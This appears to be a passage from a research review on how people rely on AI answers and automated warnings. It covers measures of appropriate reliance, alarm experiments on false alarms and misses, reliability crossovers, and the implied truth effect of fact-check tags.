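Researchers don't agree on which cases to count when they measure reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways of defining appropriate reliance. Suppose a user starts with a wrong answer, the AI gives the same wrong answer, and the user keeps it. Ten studies used what the review calls the traditional view, which counts this as over-reliance. Another ten used Schemmer's measures, RAIR and RSR, which exclude the case because nobody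 can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Two experiments could therefore report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour. The exclusion also limits what RAIR and RSR can show about warnings. An AI that repeats a user's mistake without a caveat may remove the user's last reason to check the answer, and these measures can't detect that effect.

Asking people for a first answer also prepares them better to judge the advice, but may make them reluctant to abandon their own answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this reluctance contributed to the low RAIR they measured. People often turn to a chatbot because they don't have an answer yet, and a programmer who asks an agent for 500 lines of code has no first draft to compare them with. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used designs with two or more steps. Twenty experiments also relied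 on lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

### Doubt and checking

A user who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but not checked, or may have checked and missed the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026) separates these cases by distinguishing skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). It also distinguishes attempted from successful verification. The review mainly covers chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, and "hallucinations" are plausible but false answers.

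People can have reason to doubt and still not check. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that a precedent in one of his filings was made up, promised it wouldn't happen again, and then cited nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

Most experiments can't show where this process fails. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification, only two examined skepticism, and none examined all three. The two listed under skepticism inferred it from behaviour, such as disagreement with the AI or how far people searched. So when a warning doesn't change reliance, researchers usually can't tell whether people ignored it or took it seriously but couldn't find the error.

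A warning can raise doubt about a wrong answer much more than it lowers reliance on that answer. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of users doubt a wrong answer, half of those check it, and half of the checks find the error. Then 15% of users catch the error and 85% rely on the answer. If a warning raises the share who doubt to 90% and nothing else changes, 22.5% catch the error and 77.5% rely on the answer. Doubt has risen by 30 percentage points, but reliance has fallen by only 7.5, a change that a small experiment could easily miss.

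The review's best-known conclusion, that general warnings about possible errors have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers, is mostly about what people did with the answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite one experiment in which an intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. A general warning gives users little help with checking answers. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them.

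People tended to rely less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources, probably because citations make checking easier. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes the evidence for citations as limited, but the review lists them among the cues with more reliable effects. Explanations without sources could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

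The review also found no study that compared error-prone topics with safer ones, so the studies it covers don't show whether people doubt a chatbot more about drug doses, for example, than about opening hours. Most of the evidence comes from quizzes, search tasks and simulated advice, since experiments with real organisations' chatbots are rare.

Blanchard's team recommends recording what people do before they decide, such as opening a source or revising an answer. In one study they cite, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's replies and logged how 77 people used the replies for a quiz, an article summary and a travel plan. People who relied too much often pasted whole paragraphs and didn't read the task carefully at the start. Some hesitated over the false information before accepting it, which their final answers alone would not show.

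Logs can also mismeasure checking, because a user may open a source without reading it, and a doctor who checks a dose from memory leaves no record. Checking everything is also a poor goal, since a user who does so gets no benefit from warnings. It is more useful to measure checking separately for answers with and without warnings. Someone who checks 70% of flagged answers and 10% of unflagged ones shows fairly high compliance with warnings and relies heavily on their absence. Someone who checks at random could have the same overall checking rate.

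Response time is another clue, especially with alarms, where a slow reaction can be as harmful as none. With a chatbot or a coding agent, researchers can time how long a user looks at an answer or an approval prompt before accepting it. A user who approves a long command in half a second probably hasn't read it. Longer times are harder to interpret, because the user may be checking the command or doing something else. Experts can also respond quickly and correctly, so response times are most informative when researchers compare the same person's responses to true and false warnings.

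### What poor reliance costs

Counting mistakes can lead to contradictory advice. Ann makes fewer good decisions than she would by accepting everything, which suggests she should rely on the assistant more. She also accepts 80% of its wrong answers, which suggests she should rely on it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point to this kind of contradiction in earlier research and trace it to a definition that combines two problems. A user can follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, and can also follow it on the wrong occasions.

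They first define the reliance level as the chance that a user takes the AI's answer when it differs from the user's own. They then compare the user's score with three others:

- The baseline is the best score from a fixed policy, either always following the AI or never following it.
- The benchmark (R) is the score of an ideal user who makes the best possible use of the available information.
- The constrained benchmark (Rᵐ) is the best score such an ideal user could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real user does.

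If B is the real user's score and Δ is the benchmark minus the baseline, the two kinds of loss are

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

If each good decision in the earlier example of Ann and Ben earns one point, and an ideal user could spot every wrong answer, the benchmark is 100. Always following the assistant gives a baseline of 80, so Δ is 20.

| | Score (B) | Best score at the same reliance level (Rᵐ) | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
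|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 68 | 100 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Ben | 92 | 100 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

Ann follows the assistant exactly as often as the ideal user would, and all of her loss comes from following it on the wrong questions. Telling her to trust it less, or to trust it more, would not help her choose the right ones.

The ideal level of reliance depends on how well users can tell the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. If 80 of 100 answers were right and users could not tell which, the best policy would be to accept all 100, and accepting only 80 would be under-reliance. Matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is therefore not a sensible goal in itself.

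Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment, published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Most of the participants' loss came from misjudging when to follow the AI (discrimination loss). They also followed it more often than an ideal user would have, but this added very little to their loss (reliance loss). Bansal's team had suspected that over-reliance was why explanations didn't help. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of important words, while the reliance loss was similar.

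The hard part of the method is estimating the benchmark, because when every question is different, researchers can't tell from the data how much an ideal user could have known about each one. Guo's team mainly used an upper bound that in effect gives the ideal user hindsight, which makes real users look worse. They also computed a lower bound by grouping similar cases, and their conclusions still held.

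The method can also measure the value of warnings. Suppose warnings are the only clue to which of the 100 answers are wrong, and that they appear on 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A user who rejects the flagged answers avoids 16 wrong ones and loses 8 right ones, which raises the score from 80 to 88. Now suppose the warnings are instead hedges as weak as those that Sadi's team found. About 14 answers would carry a hedge, and 9 of those would be right, so a user who could only accept or reject answers would do best to ignore the hedges. The hedges would therefore add nothing to the benchmark, and would help only by showing users which answers to check.

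### Confidence in single answers

Another approach asks people how likely each answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* and compared people's confidence with the model's own. According to UC Irvine (2025), where the researchers work, 301 people each judged a set of 40 questions.

The comparison gives two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. To see how well calibrated people or the model are, researchers can group answers by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measure this ability with the AUC, the same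 quantity as the AUROC used for hedges, but calculated from people's or the model's confidence in each answer.

If Ann puts 80% confidence in every answer, she is perfectly calibrated, because 80% of the answers are right, but her AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. If Ben puts 95% confidence in the answers he accepts and 20% in those he rejects, he is also perfectly calibrated, because 76 of his 80 accepted answers and 4 of his 20 rejected ones are right. His AUC is about 0.88.

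With the models' default answers, people overestimated how often the models were right. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's confidence. This suggests that the models' confidence contained useful information about their errors that was missing from their usual wording. But a small discrimination gap isn't always a good sign, because the gap would also be small if neither the model nor its users could tell right answers from wrong ones.

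Asking people how much they trust a single AI answer may add little to asking how likely it is to be accurate. Ventura and colleagues had 418 people in the UK rate their trust in each of 15 AI assessments of skin lesions, along with its trustworthiness and likely accuracy. Participants struggled to distinguish the three. A probability is also easier to score, because a 70% estimate has a definite meaning, unlike a trust rating of 5 out of 7.

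Ventura's team measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the AI's actual performance on the cases they saw. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and which set they saw explained much more of the variation in this distance than what they had learned about the AI beforehand. This may partly reflect how the measure works, because someone who gives every case the same rating will look well calibrated if the AI happens to perform at that level and badly calibrated if it doesn't.

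### Why lower trust is not better calibration

Suppose the assistant's developer adds a disclaimer, and Ann trusts the assistant less. She now accepts 60 answers, still at random, of which 48 are right and 12 are wrong. She accepts a quarter fewer wrong answers than before, but she also rejects 32 right answers instead of 16, so her good decisions drop from 68 to 56. The answers she accepts are still right only 80% of the time.

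A user who rejected everything an AI assistant said would have no over-reliance. An experiment that reported only trust, or only over-reliance, would count a warning that had this effect as a success. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance and only 8 measured under-reliance. Blanchard's team notes that the three interventions Bo and colleagues tested, including a disclaimer, all reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

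The same mistake is possible in the other direction. If Ann accepted 90 answers at random, her good decisions would rise from 68 to 74, although she would be no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) may report an example of this. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

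Lower trust can bring a user's average confidence closer to the truth, and the people in Steyvers's experiments started out too confident. It can also be sensible when errors are serious. If Ann accepts 60 answers instead of 80, she avoids 4 wrong ones but loses 16 right ones, which is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as rejecting a right one. But in that case she would do even better to reject everything, because her choices don't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. An experiment shows that a warning improved calibration in the fuller sense only if acceptance of wrong answers fell by a larger proportion than acceptance of right ones.

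## How false and missed warnings change behaviour in the laboratory

Alarm researchers can set how often an alarm is false and how often it misses a fault. They then record which alarms people answer, how quickly they answer and what they check, so their results depend less on trust ratings. Most participants were students at simulated control panels, but these experiments still separate the effects of false and missed warnings more clearly than a test of a real chatbot could.

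### The cry-wolf effect and probability matching

People who have experienced false alarms may respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all. This is called the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz studied it in *Cry Wolf* (1984), looking at the pacing of warnings, the probability of the threat and time pressure. The book also covers attempts to restore a warning's credibility by explaining what caused the false alarms.

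Getty and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people responded to alarms with different PPVs (the share of alarms that are true). According to Manzey and colleagues, most responses were immediate when at least 39% of alarms were true, even if the majority were false. Responses became clearly slower when only 25% were true.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. Most students answered about the same share of alarms as were true, a pattern called probability matching. Only about 10% answered every alarm when 75% were true or ignored every alarm when 25% were.

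Probability matching leads to more mistakes than answering every alarm, although it seems reasonable. If 75% of alarms are true and nothing distinguishes the true ones, someone who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice only 62.5% of the time, compared with 75% for someone who answers them all. Ann likewise did worse by accepting a random 80% of answers than she would have by accepting them all.

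### When people can't check an alarm

Manzey's team tested a wider range of alarms in four experiments, with 256 students playing operators in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a red light marked those the system judged faulty and a green light marked the rest. The students could send each container for rework or let it pass, and they also had to do sums to order chemicals. The alarm always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones, but faults were more common for some groups than others, which produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

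In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether a light was right. They practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision. The experimenters then told them exactly how often each light was right, so ignorance of the odds can't explain their later decisions. Students earned two points for each right decision, lost two for each wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each correct order of chemicals.

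By the second block of 100 containers, students answered about 16% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and almost all of them at 0.7 and 0.9. The averages at the lower PPVs look like probability matching, but few individuals behaved like the average. The published totals and test statistics imply these counts:

| PPV | Ignored over 90% of alarms | Answered some | Answered over 90% | Average response rate of those who answered some |
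|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

Of the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 responded to some alarms, usually a larger share than were true. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students were reluctant to ignore alarms altogether and settled on a compromise.

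The students who ignored everything had arithmetic on their side. If p is the PPV and a person answers a randomly chosen share r of the alarms, then

Share of right decisions = (1 − p) + r(2p − 1)

When p is below 0.5, the second term is negative, so answering more alarms lowers the score. At a PPV of 0.3, ignoring all alarms makes 70% of decisions correct, and answering 30% of them makes 58% correct. Answering 47%, as the five students in the middle of the table did on average, makes 51% correct. Ignoring alarms also saves time, and the groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less completed more orders.

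But people can make the right decision most of the time and still miss every fault. At a PPV of 0.1, about 5 in 100 containers were faulty, and the alarm flagged 4 of those along with 38 good ones. A student who ignored all 42 alarms was right 38 times but let every faulty container through. Similarly, someone who dismisses every caveat about drug doses because most are needless could be right nearly every time and still come to harm.

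Whether to ignore alarms therefore depends on what each mistake costs. If a missed fault costs m and a needless response costs f, answering is the better policy when

p > f ÷ (f + m)

The experiment scored both mistakes the same, so the threshold was 0.5. If missing a fault were nine times as bad as answering a false alarm, the threshold would be 0.1. Answering every alarm would then make sense in every group except the lowest, where answering and ignoring alarms would score about the same.

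### When people can check

The second experiment gave 80 other students a way to check whether an alarm was true. A check took about eight seconds, always gave the right answer and interrupted work on the orders. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Of the 32 students with PPVs of 0.1 or 0.3, only two ignored more than half of the alarms in the second block, and none ignored over 90%. Students checked most alarms, even when nine in ten were false.

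Students now made the best decisions when the alarms were least reliable. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at a PPV of 0.1 and 95% at 0.3, compared with 82% at 0.7 and 87% at 0.9. With the more reliable alarms, they often acted without checking and so sent good containers for rework.

This checking took time. In the three groups with the lowest PPVs, students sent an average of 60.5 orders per block, compared with 74.7 in the groups with the same PPVs in the first experiment.

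Some of the checks probably weren't worth that time. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes a rule by Yang for deciding when to check. If a check costs c, and a right decision is worth v more than a wrong one for true and false alarms alike, checking pays when

c ÷ v < PPV < 1 − c ÷ v

It is better to ignore the alarm below this range and to act without checking above it. In the chemical plant, v was four points. The first experiment suggests that eight seconds of work on orders earned about 1.15 points, so checking was worthwhile at PPVs between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. At a PPV of 0.1, a check gained 0.4 points on average but took time that could have earned more than a point on orders.

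By this estimate, the 0.1 group should have ignored its alarms and the 0.9 group should have acted on them directly. The 0.9 group mostly did so, but the 0.1 group kept checking. Students accepted a 10% chance of reworking a good container but not a 10% chance of passing a faulty one, although both mistakes lost them the same number of points. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant story made missed faults seem worse than their effect on the score, and that people may find it more forgivable to be wrong after following an aid than after ignoring it.

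In the third experiment, with 60 students, each check took about 14 seconds. At the same earning rate, students could have earned about two points in that time, as much as a check could gain them on average even at a PPV of 0.5. Yet they checked only slightly less often, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Being busy had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had a third task, replacing coolant by opening and closing valves in order. The group with a PPV of 0.1 now ignored most alarms, and three of its 12 students ignored over 90%. The group at 0.7 acted on most alarms without checking. Checking was still the most common response at 0.3 and 0.5.

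Bliss (2003) reviewed studies in which at least half of the alarms were true. According to Manzey's team, no more than 12% of people responded in an all-or-nothing way in studies that let them check alarms, compared with up to 52% in studies that didn't. Bliss and Dunn (2000) found that a higher workload strengthened the cry-wolf effect.

So the same false-warning rate can lead people to ignore warnings in one setting and check them carefully in another. Users of an AI assistant can usually check an answer, but checking may take minutes and still not show whether the answer is right, and many people use an assistant because they are short of time. They are probably closer to the students in the first and fourth experiments than to those in the second. The chemical plant task was also simpler than most real work, since answering an alarm took only a couple of clicks. Field tests are needed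 to find out whether professionals behave the same way with real alarms.

### Whether false alarms and misses do separate harm

Meyer's distinction implies that false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence. This assumes that people respond rationally, with compliance depending only on PPV and reliance on silence only on NPV. A smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast, but has never missed a fire, gives people reason to doubt its alarms but not its silence.

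In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots as they flew a simulated drone, searched the ground for targets and watched a set of gauges for system failures. One group had no alarm for these failures, and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm went off falsely three times and missed one failure, while a fourth group's went off falsely once and missed three.

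| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges after an alarm, when busy | 19 s (after the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Misses made pilots watch the gauges more but did not slow their response to an alarm. False alarms slowed that response greatly, even though there were only three. Both results fit Meyer's prediction. But pilots in the false-alarm group also spent about twice as much time watching the gauges in quiet periods as pilots with a perfect alarm. The false alarms might have made these pilots rely less on the alarm's silence, or the pilots might have been reacting to the one failure that their alarm missed.

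In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) removed this ambiguity by having each imperfect alarm make only one kind of error. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of its safe range in half of them. Both imperfect alarms were right on 60% of trials, and the experimenters told students which kind of error to expect.

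| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms only | Misses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms (out of 40 failures) | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms (out of 40 normal trials) | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Students' detection of failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Average response time | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

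As Meyer would expect, misses did not reduce compliance. When the miss-prone alarm sounded, students always agreed with it and responded as fast as those with a perfect alarm. They also watched closely when it was silent and caught 95% of the failures it missed, but this vigilance also led them to report a failure on 18% of the normal trials.

Students with an alarm prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to true alarms as students with a perfect one. They still accepted 35% of the false alarms, although they could have checked the gauge. They were also worse at detecting failures than students who had no alarm.

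The evidence against Meyer's prediction comes from the joystick task. Dixon's team measured tracking error in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. In the false-alarm group, silence was completely trustworthy, so students could have left the gauge alone until an alarm sounded. Yet their average error was 243, far higher than with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they were watching the gauge anyway. (The technical report gives an error of 131 with the perfect alarm and 98 with none, but describes this as a possible improvement, so the two figures are probably the wrong way round. Either figure is well below 243.)

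Students in the false-alarm group who looked at the gauge early may instead have been preparing for an alarm, without distrusting the silence. The group heard an alarm on 72 of its 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. Dixon and colleagues mention this possibility but point out that the students still responded slowly. They also suggest that frequent alarms may disrupt other work simply by grabbing attention, or that obvious errors may lower trust in the whole system.

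The claim that false alarms do more harm than misses also rests on mixed results. The false-alarm group was clearly worse at detecting failures, but its higher tracking error (243 compared with 182 in the miss group) could have been due to chance. Each group had only eight students, and the analysis left out one from the miss group.

### Why false alarms might affect reliance on silence

Rice (2009) and Rice and McCarley (2011) proposed that false alarms have wider effects than misses because people notice false alarms more easily. A false alarm makes a noise and turns out to be wrong, while a miss may pass unnoticed.

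Wiczorek and colleagues tested this idea by making both kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students looked at blurred grids of nine digits and said whether each contained a 3. Before most grids, a red cue indicated a 3 or a green cue indicated none, and after every grid the students learned whether their answer was right. The experimenters changed the reliability of one colour at a time. They also avoided perfect cues, because the earlier results might have depended on an alarm that never made one of the two kinds of error.

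The effect still went in only one direction. Changing the share of correct green cues from 75% to 95% had no clear effect on how students responded to red ones. But students made measurable use of the green cues only when 95% of the red cues were correct, not when 75% were, even though 90% of the green cues were correct in both cases.

Visibility alone can't explain this result, because the green cues and their errors were as visible as the red ones. Wiczorek's team suggests that people may still pay more attention to alarms, or that they fear misses more and so stop relying on silence at any sign of trouble. Fear of misses would also explain why students in the chemical plant kept checking alarms that were nearly always false.

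Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found the same one-way effect in response times. The effect was not clear in students' estimates of their confidence, so people may act more cautiously after false alarms without reporting less confidence in the system when it gives no warning. Meyer and colleagues conclude that compliance and reliance are "separate, but related, forms of trust".

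Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017) question whether trust explains both compliance and reliance. In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, they used mediation analysis, which tests whether one thing affects another by way of a third. False alarms appeared to reduce compliance by reducing trust, but the evidence suggested that trust did not link misses to reliance in the same way. Perhaps people who have seen a system miss failures watch more closely because they have learned that they need to, however much they trust it. Some components of trust helped to explain both compliance and reliance, but only when the risk was high.

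The chemical plant experiments are the best evidence that people can still rely on the absence of a warning when a system often gives false alarms. In the second experiment, the group with the most false alarms, nine for every true one, checked almost none of its green lights. The next group had fewer false alarms but checked about 40% of its green lights. This difference seems to be due to misses, which rose from about one per 100 containers in the first group to about four in the next. If false alarms had damaged trust in the whole system, the first group should have checked more green lights than the next.

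The results may conflict partly because Manzey and colleagues told students exactly how often each light was right. Students who must judge this from experience may trust the silences less because they have come to distrust the alarms. Users of AI assistants must also judge from experience, since developers rarely tell them how often a hedge is justified or how often an unhedged answer is wrong.

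Researchers broadly agree that missed warnings do little to reduce people's compliance with the warnings they do receive. They disagree about whether false alarms reliably reduce people's reliance on the absence of a warning, and about why this happens when it does.

### Which error is worse

Because lowering an alarm's threshold trades misses for false alarms, the useful question for a designer is whether people do better after the trade.

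*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) compared two alarms used by student pilots who watched for collisions while doing a tracking task. Each alarm was right in 75% of cases, but the first made ten false alarms and ten misses, while the second made more false alarms (16) and fewer misses (four). Pilots complied less with the second alarm but detected collisions more accurately and tracked better.

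The alarms were very different, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Dixon and colleagues. In the pilots' study, the lower threshold reduced the PPV only from 78% to 72% and raised the NPV from 71% to 82%. The false-alarm-prone system in the joystick experiment had a PPV of 56%. Extra false alarms may be worth accepting when they remove many misses and leave most alarms true. The two alarms in the pilots' study were also tested in separate experiments, so other differences between the pilots may have contributed.

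Other results are mixed. Colcombe reported in a dissertation that aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking and worse memory. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support*, studied air traffic controllers and found a marginal trend in the other direction, with worse performance when the system was prone to misses. Which kind of error is worse depends on how many errors of each kind there are, how serious the consequences are and what else people have to do.

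### The 70% crossover

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how unreliable an aid can be before people would do better without it. For each result, they compared people's performance with an imperfect aid to their performance without one, then related the difference to the aid's reliability. According to Schuler's summary, aids that were right more than about 70% of the time improved performance on balance, and less reliable ones worsened it.

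An unreliable aid can do harm because people keep using it. Wickens and Colcombe estimate that people do better without an aid once its reliability falls below about 75%, but note that people may continue to depend on it anyway. They are most tempted to do so when they are busy. Wickens and Dixon found that people tended to protect their other task when the aid was poor, so performance suffered mostly on the task the aid was meant to support.

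The crossover is an average, not a fixed limit. Reliability explained 41% of the variation between results, and the rest depended on other things, such as how hard the task was and which errors the aid made. Reliability here means the share of all cases in which the aid was right, whether it sounded or stayed silent. If only 5% of cases are faulty, an alarm that never sounds is 95% reliable but useless. The alarm in the chemical plant was right in about 61% of cases when its PPV was 0.1 and in about 76% when its PPV was 0.9, although its ability to tell good containers from bad ones had not changed.

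Schuler later combined 22 studies of people doing two or more tasks at once. For every 10-point rise in the PPV, the share of alarms that people acted on without checking rose by about 7 points. For every 10-point rise in the NPV, the share of silences they accepted without checking rose by about 9 points. The difference between these two increases could easily be due to chance. The analysis compared responses to alarms only with the PPV and responses to silences only with the NPV, so it can't show whether false alarms also reduce reliance on silence.

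In the same analysis, people became more likely to follow an alarm than to check it at a PPV of about 70%. For silences, the switch came at an NPV of about 60%. Schuler takes the similarity to the earlier crossover as a sign that people check when they should. That conclusion is weak because the data on checking came from only three articles for alarms and two for silences, and because Wickens and Dixon's crossover is about how well people perform, while Schuler's is about what they choose to do. By Yang's rule, the right point to stop checking also depends on the loss from making a check. If that loss is a tenth of the loss from a wrong decision, alarms are worth checking until 90% of them are true.

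The same caution applies to AI assistants. If a hedge on a wrong answer and no hedge on a right answer both count as correct, the hedging that Sadi and colleagues recorded was about 60% reliable, which is below the crossover. Yet removing every hedge would lower that figure to 56%, because only 56% of the answers were right. The crossover also comes from tasks that people could do without the aid, such as reading a gauge. Many people ask an assistant questions they could not answer alone, so their performance without it is a poor standard for judging its warnings.

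## When the absence of a warning is taken as a sign of safety

Operators who trust an alarm stop watching the gauge while the alarm is silent, and users of an AI assistant can likewise stop checking answers that carry no hedge. This is partly rational, because if an assistant hedges more often on wrong answers than on right ones, its unhedged answers are wrong less often than its answers overall. How much less often depends largely on the hit rate (the share of wrong answers that the assistant hedges), which users can't see.

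### How much silence should reassure

Bayes' theorem is easiest to apply here with odds, meaning the chance that an answer is wrong divided by the chance that it is right. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-warning rate,

Odds of an error without a warning = overall odds of an error × (1 − H) ÷ (1 − F)

How strongly a missing warning suggests that an answer is right depends on how often wrong answers go without a warning compared with right ones. If the two rates are equal, a missing warning is no evidence either way. If the assistant rarely warns about right answers, a missing warning lowers the odds of an error by roughly the share of errors the assistant flags, so it can't halve those odds unless the assistant flags at least half of its errors.

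For the five open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested, the fraction is 0.85 (75.3% ÷ 88.9%). A missing hedge therefore lowered the chance of an error only from 44.3% to 40%.

Someone who assumed that the models usually flag their errors would conclude much more from the absence of a warning. The table holds the false-warning rate at 11.1% and varies only the hit rate. The last column applies the same rates to an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time.

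| Hit rate | Chance that an unhedged answer is wrong, if 44.3% of all answers are | The same, if 5% of all answers are |
|---|---|---|
| 24.7% (actual) | 40% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 31% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 15% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 4% | 0.3% |

With the more accurate assistant, a user who assumed a hit rate of 80% would check an unhedged answer only if an error would be at least 85 times as bad as having to check it. The right threshold is about 23 times.

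How often warnings appear gives users some idea of the hit rate, the share of wrong answers that carry a warning. When warnings are rare, their absence is never very informative, even though the warnings themselves can be. If 5% of answers are wrong and only 2% carry a warning, the chance of an error in an answer without a warning falls only from 5% to about 3%, even if every warning is on a wrong answer.

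Whether a question is complete can matter more than whether the answer is hedged. Based on the published rates, about 35% of the models' unhedged answers to complete questions were wrong, as were about 48% of their unhedged answers to questions with the key reference missing. An unhedged answer to an incomplete question was therefore more likely to be wrong than the average answer, hedged or not, to a complete one (39%).

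### The implied truth effect

The best evidence on how people interpret missing warnings comes from research on news headlines. In December 2016, Facebook began putting "Disputed" tags on stories that fact-checkers had debunked. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so an untagged story might be one they had approved or one they had never seen. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested whether tagging some false headlines makes people believe the untagged ones more.

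They began with a formal model of a reader who uses Bayes' theorem. The reader has a prior belief about whether a headline is true, and estimates how likely fact-checkers are to have checked it and how likely they are to make a mistake. In this model, a warning always lowers belief in a headline, and the absence of a warning always raises it.

A simple version shows why. If c is the chance that someone checked a headline and e is the chance that a check gives the wrong verdict, the hit rate is c(1 − e) and the false-warning rate is ce. The hit rate is higher as long as checkers are right more often than wrong, so the absence of a tag is always at least slightly reassuring. How reassuring it is depends mostly on c. Suppose half of all headlines are false and one check in ten is mistaken. A reader who thinks fact-checkers examine half of all headlines should put the chance that an untagged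 one is false at 37%, compared with 49% for a reader who thinks they examine one in twenty.

In the model, fact-checkers could remedy this problem by marking the true headlines they have checked as well as the false ones. A headline with no mark must then be unchecked. Since true and false headlines are equally likely to be unchecked, the missing mark is no longer a reason to believe the headline.

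In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans each rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no tags, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the group without tags gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. The other group gave an average of 0.187 to tagged false headlines and 0.229 to untagged ones. The average rating of true headlines, which were never tagged, was also higher in the second group (0.542 compared with 0.530). Overall, the increase for untagged headlines, known as the implied truth effect, was about a third as large as the decrease caused by a warning (0.011 compared with 0.032).

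Both effects were small, and Pennycook's team suspected that many people hadn't noticed the tags or hadn't understood them. When the researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them.

The second experiment used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants, all willing to share political content online, said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. The researchers told them that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines and explained what a missing stamp could mean. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamped on three-quarters of the true headlines.

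| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

When only "FALSE" stamps were used, people became more willing to share unstamped headlines, and the increase was larger for false ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. It also meant that fewer people believed fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines (16.0% with both kinds of stamp, compared with 38.3% with "FALSE" stamps alone). However, it made people less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked.

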